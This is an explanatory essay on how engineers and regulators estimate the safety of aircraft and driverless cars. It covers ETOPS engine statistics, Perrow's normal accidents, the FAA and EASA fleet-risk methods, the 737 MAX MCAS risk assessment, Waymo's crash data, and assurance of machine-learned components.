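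Approval depended largely on how often engines of the same model had shut down in flight across the world fleet. For 180 minutes, the target was about 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With two engines, the first shutdown occurs at twice that rate, and the other engine then has to run for up to three hours:

(2 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) × (3 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This applies to the part of the route farthest from an airport, and it is within the factor of three that the FAA can accept for a catastrophic condition. It also assumes that the engines fail independently. The rules therefore restrict airlines from having the same mechanic do the same work on both engines in one maintenance visit.

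Engineers need 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to show with 95 per cent confidence that the shutdown rate is no more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Airlines could collect those hours on shorter routes first, but Boeing wanted the 777 to cross oceans from its first day in service. One aircraft made 1,000 test flights, and the engine manufacturer ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights. If the test flights had averaged three hours, the aircraft's two engines would have accumulated a total of 6,000 hours. Even without a shutdown, that would show only that the rate was no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 25 times the target.

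The FAA nevertheless approved the 777 for 180 minutes in May 1995, before it carried passengers. The case for approval therefore relied heavily on experience with earlier engines and on evidence that Boeing had dealt with the causes of past shutdowns. US rules now explicitly require a manufacturer seeking such early approval to identify relevant problems on its previous aircraft and explain how the new one avoids them. European regulators initially allowed the 777 only 120 minutes and required a year's experience before allowing 180.

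In the 777's most serious loss of power, on 17 January 2008, ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to both engines of a British Airways aircraft approaching Heathrow. The aircraft came down short of the runway, and all 152 people aboard survived. If this had happened in mid-ocean, a low rate of individual engine shutdowns would not have helped, because both engines lost power from the same cause.

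### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that experience could prevent every serious accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in a system if its parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and if it is also "tightly coupled", so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

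In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells one of Perrow's examples, in which the innocuous addition to an airliner was a coffee maker. The aircraft eventually had to land without flaps, reverse thrust or antiskid brakes, and it ran off the end of the runway.

A system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three failures. If each combination had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident in a given year, the system would have an accident about every six years, almost certainly from a different combination each time. No analyst could examine every combination. But most combinations of three failures on an aircraft are harmless, and designers can make more of them harmless by separating systems.

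Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, accepts Perrow's argument but adds "epistemic accidents", which happen because engineers reasonably believed something false. He suggests that the 2011 flooding of the Fukushima nuclear plant was one. Its defences worked as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible earthquake and therefore the largest tsunami. Downer concedes that some critics think better seismology was available.

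The distinction affects how much engineers can learn from an accident. After a normal accident, investigators find that valves stick and warning lights fail, which everyone already knew, and the same combination may never recur. After an epistemic accident, they find a mistaken belief that would have caused more accidents if nobody had corrected it. Downer thinks this is why aviation has been able to improve so much.

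He probably underestimates what engineers can learn from unusual combinations of events. If a galley fire disables the brakes, moving the brake wiring also prevents accidents that start with an oven or a reading light. The incident on Malaysia Airlines 124 required two sensor failures and a restart in a particular order, yet the investigation found one software fault that the manufacturer could remove.

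Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, gave another reply after studying air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They argued that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents by training constantly, encouraging people to report problems and duplicating important checks. Perrow's defenders can answer that these organisations still have some accidents, and that extra checks and backups add interactions of their own. But his theory does not predict how often accidents will happen. According to Boeing's figures, the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between the past two decades. This does not refute Perrow, but it shows that accidents can become much rarer even if they are inevitable.

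### A radically new design

Downer would expect a new aircraft unlike any before it to have more accidents than the safety predictions made before it enters service. Accidents should then become rarer if the manufacturer builds many similar aircraft and learns from their failures. Perrow thinks novelty matters less than complexity and coupling, so a new design with fewer interactions could be safer from the start, while a more complicated one would keep having accidents even after decades of experience.

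Downer's main example is Concorde, which had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. That is 20 per million, nearly 40 times the average of 0.52 fatal hull losses per million flights that Boeing gives for all commercial jets since 1959. However, the same calculation would have given a rate of zero the day before the crash. Even an aircraft with the average rate would have had a 2.6 per cent chance of at least one such crash in 50,000 flights, and Concorde attracts attention as an example partly because it crashed.

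Downer's other example is nuclear reactors. There are only about 400, in many designs, and he cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, a far higher rate than official assessments predicted. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one about every seven and a half years. The high rate fits Downer's theory, but it fits Perrow's equally well, because reactors are also complex and tightly coupled. Airliners are a better test of the two theories. They too are complex and tightly coupled, but they have become very safe, which favours Downer.

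Innovation has also made flying safer. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that jets with fly-by-wire controls and automatic protection against dangerous manoeuvres have had 91 per cent fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. The fly-by-wire jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. Airbus sells such aircraft, and differences in age, airlines and routes may explain part of the gap. But if a regulator had refused fly-by-wire because it had not yet been proven in airline service, more people would probably have died.

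When a new structure has no service record, engineers can plan to build one cautiously. *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation* recommends setting an explicit safety target during design, then adjusting inspection methods and frequency as service results arrive.

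## Finding faults in service and deciding how long to keep flying

Airlines discover some of an aircraft's remaining faults by flying it. Regulators use the term "continued airworthiness" for the work of keeping an approved aircraft type safe after delivery. The hardest decision comes when engineers have found a dangerous fault but can't repair every aircraft at once. The regulator must then either ground the fleet or let it fly with a known fault for days, months or years.

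### From the first report to the repair

The FAA bases these decisions on a calculation that it sets out in the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. The handbook dates from 2011, and the FAA published a draft revision in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft includes an invented case about a small airliner, the ACME 10P. A control unit for the passenger entertainment system starts to smoke and spark above the cabin ceiling, and the case then goes through these stages:

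1. **Report.** The manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that a reportable failure has occurred. EASA allows 72 hours. Airlines also file their own reports.
2. **Investigation.** An FAA engineer learns that a capacitor short-circuited and finds eight earlier cases in the records. Only in the latest one did the short circuit burn through the unit's protective case.
3. **Risk estimate.** The engineer calculates how many deaths to expect if nobody corrects the fault.
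4. **Decision.** An FAA review board decides whether to make a repair compulsory.
5. **Service bulletin.** The manufacturer designs new circuit boards and sends airlines instructions for fitting them. A bulletin alone does not normally oblige an airline to act.
6. **Airworthiness directive.** The FAA proposes a directive, considers comments and makes the repair law. In urgent cases it can skip the comments.
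7. **Compliance period.** Airlines have until the deadline to finish the work. Here the manufacturer proposes two years.

The FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, a draft policy statement that accompanies the handbook, sometimes allows the agency to issue a directive before anyone has calculated the risk. Regulators acted quickly on the A320's L104 software, which most operators had replaced within days of Airbus's alert.

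### Fleet risk and individual risk

Fleet risk is the number of deaths to expect across all affected aircraft over a given period. For a fault with a constant failure rate,

fleet risk = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

- F is how often the triggering event happens per flight hour.
- U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, N the number of aircraft and T the number of days.
- CP is the conditional probability that the event leads to an accident.
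- FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the share of people aboard who die in an average accident of that kind.
- EO is the number of people aboard.

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person aboard dies in a given flight hour:

individual risk = F × CP × FIR

A design fault is present all the time, so it has no frequency of its own. The analyst therefore sets F to the frequency of another event that leads to the accident, such as a sensor failure that triggers the faulty software.

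Under FAA guidelines, a fault probably needs a compulsory repair if fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life is above three deaths, or if individual risk is above 10⁻⁷ per hour. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people aboard, the analyst leaves out EO and uses a limit of 0.02, which is three deaths divided by 150. This prevents small aircraft from getting less protection because they carry fewer people.

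The same fleet limits apply to the period before the repair. They fall to one death, or 0.0067, if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. The FAA considers urgent action if individual risk is above 10⁻⁶ per hour, and says airliners should not carry passengers, even briefly, if it is above 10⁻⁵ per hour. The review board may depart from the guidelines, but the FAA expects this to be rare.

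For the ACME 10P, which carries 78 people, the calculation is:

1. Nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours give F = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. An average of 335 aircraft will each fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, or about 8.5 million hours in total. The expected number of short circuits is 8.8.
3. One short circuit in nine burned through the case. The engineer judges that 1 burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrolled fire and that 9 such fires in 10 would cause a crash, so CP = 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005. The expected number of crashes is 0.044.
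4. On average, 68 per cent of the people aboard die in such a crash, which gives 0.044 × 0.68 = 0.030.

This is above 0.02, so the fault needs a compulsory repair, even though the individual risk is only 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The new parts and the directive will take a year to prepare. If airlines then spread the work evenly over two years, the average aircraft flies with the fault for two years in total. For the 562 aircraft now in service, the risk over that time is 0.003, so the two-year deadline is acceptable.

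The FAA also calculates how long the fleet could fly before using up the risk allowance of 0.02. These inputs give about 4,800 days, but the handbook prints 400. Its worksheet also lists the chance of an uncontrolled fire as 1 in 4 in one place, although the calculation uses 1 in 20. With 1 in 4, the risk before repair would be 0.015, only just within the guideline. Both probabilities are matters of judgment, and the choice between them changes the calculated risk fivefold.

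### Cracks and ageing fleets

For fatigue cracks the analyst can't use a constant F, because older aircraft are more likely to fail. The FAA uses a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of failure by age t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is a characteristic life and β describes how steeply the failure rate rises. For aluminium structures the FAA uses β = 4. If η is 100,000 flights, an aircraft that has made 20,000 flights has a 0.23 per cent chance of failing in its next 5,000. For one that has made 40,000 flights, the chance is 1.5 per cent, nearly seven times as high.

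Analysts often don't know which aircraft have cracks, since mechanics may not have inspected most of the fleet. The FAA therefore has them define failure as damage large enough to cause an accident. Nobody could overlook such damage, so every uninspected aircraft still flying counts as not having failed. If a mechanic finds a small crack, the analyst adds to the aircraft's age the time the crack would have taken to grow large enough to cause an accident, and counts the aircraft as a failure at that later age. The analyst then multiplies the result by the chance that nobody finds a crack in time.

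### EASA's reaction time

EASA's guidance to rule 21.A.3B, its rule on airworthiness directives, starts from the life of one aircraft instead of the whole fleet. EASA takes 10⁻⁷ per hour as the target rate for catastrophic accidents with airworthiness causes. Over a life of 60,000 hours, that gives an aircraft a total risk of 0.006. EASA allows a quarter of this, 0.0015, for flying with known faults, and assumes ten such periods in the aircraft's life. Each period can therefore use 0.00015, and

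average reaction time = 0.00015 ÷ accident rate due to the fault

| Accidents per flight hour due to the fault | Average reaction time | At 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | 18 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 hours | Less than 2 days |

The ten periods are an assumption, like the hundred catastrophic conditions behind the 10⁻⁹ limit. The method is meant to let airlines keep flying while limiting the risk any one aircraft accumulates.

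The two methods can give different results. In the ACME case, the accident rate is F × CP, or 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which gives an average reaction time of 28,800 hours. At 2.1 hours a day, that is nearly 38 years, longer than the aircraft will fly. The FAA's method still leads to a compulsory repair because it adds up small risks across the fleet. With EASA's allowance, expected accidents grow with fleet size, reaching 0.15 per fault for 1,000 aircraft.

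### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had a new flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack became too high in certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may cause the condition applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed the function to depend on one sensor.

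The classification also depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance assumed they would recognise and react to a runaway tail within four seconds. In a simulator in late 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which followed an 18-month investigation, Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

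During flight testing, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The hazard assessment still described an MCAS failure using the earlier limits. Boeing had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one, although each new activation could move the tail further. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that none of this had violated its process, and the FAA's own review in early 2019 found no breach of the regulations.

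The FAA had little chance of noticing the problem independently. It relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier 737s, and Boeing did not include MCAS, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

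### The estimate after Lion Air

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated a dangerously high angle of attack, and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The directive warned of "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain", according to a briefing paper for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), and referred crews to existing procedures. Neither document named MCAS.

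On 3 December the FAA used its TARAM method to estimate the remaining risk. It assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unintended MCAS activation. It predicted that, if Boeing did not correct MCAS, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force.

The prediction was almost a thousand times the 2025 draft's guideline of three deaths, so it did not support leaving MCAS unchanged. The FAA had already decided to require a redesign. It still had to decide whether the MAX could keep flying until the new software arrived, which it expected by July 2019.

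The House committee describes the estimate as one crash every two years, but that average is for the eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's prediction implied

15 ÷ (4,800 × 3,000 × 30) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per flight hour

At that rate, a fleet averaging 400 aircraft would have had about 0.024 expected crashes in the seven months to July. With about 190 deaths per crash, that is between four and five expected deaths, well above the draft handbook's limit of one for preventing a second accident. The low expected number of crashes helps explain why waiting could look acceptable.

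### Why the MAX kept flying

FAA officials relied on pilots to prevent a crash in the meantime. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that the changes to MCAS could wait because "pilots are part of the system". A Boeing official had given the same reason to American Airlines pilots in November 2018, when he rejected the idea that one sensor could bring the aircraft down. He expected the new software in about six weeks, but by March Boeing's target was 12 April.

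Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In written answers, he acknowledged that the agency had known about the false sensor reading and how MCAS responded to it. That was enough to order a design change, even though an accident investigation can take a year or more to establish every cause.

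Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original software. In February 2019, FAA officials told two senior House members that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

### What the second crash showed

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. A false angle-of-attack reading had again triggered MCAS. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the procedure required, but could not turn the manual wheel against the air loads. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

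In the 132 days after the Lion Air crash, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flew roughly 340,000 hours in that period. The FAA's estimate implied 0.012 crashes over those hours, or about a 1 in 85 chance of one.

One crash can't establish a precise rate, but we can see which part of the estimate was probably wrong. If 1 pilot in 100 would fail, 15 crashes would require about 1,500 unintended activations. At that rate, we would expect 1.2 activations in 340,000 hours. There was one known activation in that time, and it ended in the Ethiopian crash. The FAA may therefore have estimated the frequency of sensor failures quite well but badly underestimated how often pilots would fail.

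There was already reason to doubt the figure of 1 in 100. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same malfunction on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. So two of the three crews known to have faced it in service crashed, although only the Ethiopian crew had received the emergency directive. American and French investigators later argued that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's mistakes, but an estimate of how pilots will respond has to include such mistakes.

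The error would have been just as serious under EASA's method. A rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour allows an average reaction time of about 4,300 hours, or 17 months. If half of all crews fail instead of one in a hundred, the rate is 50 times higher and the reaction time falls to about ten days.

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash. Other regulators soon followed, including the FAA on 13 March. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) says investigations then identified seven safety issues that played a role in the crashes. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does not activate repeatedly, and the new software uses both flight-control computers at once. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020.

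### Where risk estimates go wrong

In the ACME case, the risk estimate depends heavily on a single burn-through in nine short circuits. At 95 per cent confidence, the true proportion could be anywhere from 0.3 to 48 per cent, which puts the fleet risk between about 0.0008 and 0.13. The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether the risk is above 0.02.

If a condition has never occurred, the FAA estimates its frequency by dividing 0.693 by the hours flown. After ten million hours without an occurrence, this gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, less than a quarter of the 95 per cent upper limit. The agency wants best estimates and discourages deliberate pessimism, because exaggerated risks would divert engineers from more dangerous faults. This approach is reasonable for ranking hundreds of problems but less reasonable for one potentially catastrophic fault, because an analyst who uses only the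 most likely value leaves out much of the risk. For example, if there is a 90 per cent chance that 1 pilot in 100 fails and a 10 per cent chance that half do, the average failure rate is 5.9 per cent, nearly six times the most likely value.

Some missing reports matter more than others. If airlines had left 18 harmless short circuits out of the ACME records, F would be three times too low but CP three times too high, and the errors would cancel. Counting one unreported burn-through, however, would double the estimated risk. The most important reports are therefore those of near-accidents, and they must reach people who understand them. In the case of UPS 2976, the FAA's safety review process never received the 2007 report of a cracked lug.

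More data will not help if the analyst has misunderstood how the fault leads to an accident. Boeing analysed an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, which pilots had practised handling. In the accidents, the crews also faced false airspeed and altitude readings, a control column that vibrated to warn of a stall, and a system that activated again after they had corrected it. An analyst with excellent data on sensor failures could still have predicted far too few crashes.

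Commercial pressure can also affect the inputs to a risk estimate. Boeing promoted the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and discouraged airlines from requiring any. In June 2017 its chief technical pilot for the 737 complained in an internal message that Lion Air might want a simulator, and blamed the airline's "own stupidity". Manufacturers supply much of the data for the FAA's risk estimates and can do the analysis themselves by agreement. They usually know the aircraft best, but they also lose money if it is grounded.

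### Faults found in time

Regulators usually order a repair before a fault has killed anyone, as they did with the 787's 248-day counter and the sensor software on the Malaysia Airlines 777. According to the FAA, people find nearly all fatigue cracks before they cause an accident, often without looking for them. In another of the FAA's invented cases, ground staff find three cracked wings because fuel is seeping out. A targeted inspection can then protect the rest of the fleet.

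According to the FAA, nearly all fatigue cracks are found before they cause an accident, often by people who are not looking for them. In another of the FAA's hypothetical cases, ground staff discover three cracked wings because fuel is leaking from them. A targeted inspection can then protect the rest of the fleet.

Grounding every aircraft type with a known fault would not necessarily save lives. Airlines might have to use older aircraft, and some passengers would travel by road, which is much more dangerous per kilometre. Hurried repairs can also introduce new faults. Regulators therefore need to estimate, even roughly, whether a fault can wait two years or must be fixed before the next flight.

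### Changes since 2020

After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and the FAA to reconsider its assumptions about pilot responses. The law also ordered an independent review of TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the handbook nor the FAA order behind it explained how uncertainty in a risk estimate should affect decisions, and it made 13 recommendations. However, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 estimate with the review panel, so the panel could not examine the case that had prompted its work.

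The 2025 draft partly addresses this criticism. It recommends recalculating the risk with high and low inputs, including human reliability, when uncertainty is large or an accident would be severe. For the MAX, changing the pilot failure rate from 1 per cent to 50 per cent would have raised predicted crashes from 15 to 750. But the draft doesn't say how the review board should choose between such results, and it still tells engineers not to add margins for uncertainty.

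Official assessments have criticized the FAA's wider oversight. In 2021 the inspector general said it was "not clear" that the agency could effectively identify future safety concerns at Boeing, as AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports. In June 2025 the NTSB named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause of the 737 MAX 9 panel blowout. It found that Boeing had known of repeated problems with how its workers recorded removing parts, and that the FAA had failed to ensure that Boeing fixed them.

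## Driverless cars and machine-learned components

No driverless car has an earlier generation with decades of service behind it, so developers have tried to show that the cars are safe by driving them. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how far the cars would have to go. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Applying the usual zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive

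3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Less severe outcomes are more common and need fewer miles:

| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
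| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for failures. Its distances give cars that really are 20 per cent better than human drivers an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. If the cars were only 5 per cent better, the distance needed to show a lower death rate would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

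### What the miles show now

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
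|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but luck can't explain the gap. If Waymo's true average over that distance were nine, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 2 per cent, so the real reduction is probably at least 85 per cent.

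These are the company's own comparisons, although it uses crash reports that the law requires and publishes the data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The evidence applies to the places where the cars have driven. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities has much snow.

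Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's test.

Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo compares crashes without considering who was at fault. If analysts count one such death, they need about 435 million miles of driving, instead of 275 million, to show that the cars match the national death rate. To leave it out, they have to judge that better driving by the Waymo could not have prevented it.

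### New software and old miles

Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND calculation assumes the car and how people use it stay the same. But Waymo's mileage total combines many software releases. The company defends this by saying that smaller groups of miles would give less statistical power, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' products when studying a technology such as automatic braking.

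Pooling miles across software versions is a reasonable way to find out whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about the release installed last week. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every three months. Each version then collects 52 million miles. If there were no deaths in those miles, engineers could conclude only that the version's death rate is below about 5.8 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. Waymo says it judges new releases through a separate safety case.

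An update can also fail to correct the fault it was written for. Waymo robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator began examining that remedy in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a table of crashes would not have revealed the problem.

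Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to these questions. In their main example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident before road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The worst case puts the other 10 per cent on a death rate only just above the human one, since that is the hardest bad rate to detect. If p is the human rate, then after n miles without a death

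confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1e^(−0.99pn))

This reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles.

The strong starting belief needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car, uses no machine learning, and can be verified by ordinary engineering methods. If that subsystem determines most of the car's safety, it may also justify pooling miles driven with different versions of the learned software.

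They then considered a new version replacing one that has driven 69 million miles without a death. The assessor has no separate belief about the new version, only some confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed when it had no record. The assessment of the old version began with a 90 per cent belief that it was extremely safe, whereas in the last row there is a 20 per cent chance that the new version is worse than the old one. Adding more miles to the old version's record eventually raises the requirement for the new one, because a very long clean record fits best with an old version that was exceptionally good and a new one that isn't.

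The same problem arises when a car's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer, when difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of driving instead of 14 per cent. The assessor in the example is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and also has a direct belief about the car's safety in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 summer ones. This is more sensible than counting all of the winter evidence or none of it, but the 90 per cent figure is still a judgment, which the drop from 14 to 9 per cent supports but does not determine.

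Operating records may be too coarse to support a safety assessment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. If the log records four failures in 50,000 decisions but not their type, the assessor has to allow for every possible mix, and the paper shows that plausible attempts to do this cautiously can still give dangerously optimistic results. Sorting the failures afterwards is also difficult, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

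### Unknown unsafe scenarios

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as its designers specified. A camera may be unable to pick out a pale lorry against a bright sky, or a specification may omit a kind of road closure. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), deals with such "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in the car's performance.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the design. An ISO draft calls the unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

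One such scenario led Waymo to recall nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites on American freeways, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

Fixing each scenario as it appears works only if there are few enough of them. Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles and then go through a billion miles of testing:

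| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | Very long, if every repair works | 1.01 million miles |

About a thousand repairs would reduce Car 2's risk by only 1 per cent. Each remaining kind of surprise is too rare to matter much alone, but together they account for 99 per cent of the original risk. Koopman calls this a heavy tail. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he suggests using observed events to identify whole classes of unusual situations, so that one repair can cover many situations nobody has met yet.

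The Good–Turing estimate could distinguish the two cars. If engineers made no repairs during the billion miles, each car would have about a thousand surprises. Car 1 would have almost no kinds of surprise that occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind in the next mile would be close to zero. Car 2 would have about 990 such kinds, so its estimated chance would be 990 in a billion, or almost one new kind per million miles. The estimate works only if engineers can agree on when two surprises are of the same kind.

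Machine learning makes rare situations harder to handle, because the rarest are also missing from the training data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares them to a lottery's grand-prize ticket, which a sample of tickets is unlikely to include. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry standards still assume a person is supervising the vehicle and focus too much on hazards that engineers have specifically identified.

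Outside testers can find some of the faults that developers miss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as human drivers. The tests also exposed several previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Testers can find failures quickly in a system that crashes this often. The same number of tests on a much safer car might find none, although its remaining failures could still matter across a large fleet.

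### Learned components in aircraft

Suppose engineers want a neural network to find the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers, and a single image can exercise nearly every line. Full statement coverage therefore shows almost nothing about whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk, because recognition depends on the weights, the numbers set during training. DO-178C also expects engineers to trace requirements to particular lines of code, which they cannot do for a requirement such as "detect the runway in rain".

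So far, regulators have concentrated on networks that stop learning before delivery. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates these "learned" systems from "learning" ones that keep changing in service, and recommends starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. It is a plan and does not provide an approved way to comply with the rules. EASA has gone into more detail, first in concept papers and then in a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, began work on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, meant to give manufacturers an agreed development process. Its drafts cover networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples.

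EASA calls its approach "learning assurance". For the runway detector, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the network must work, such as the permitted weather, lighting, runway types and camera angles.
2. They show that the training and test images represent those conditions and have correct labels, and they keep the test images out of training.
3. They measure the trained network's errors on the test images, estimate how much worse it could do on new ones, and check that small changes to an image don't change the answer.
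4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify that it still behaves the same way.
5. In flight, a monitor checks whether conditions are still within the defined range.

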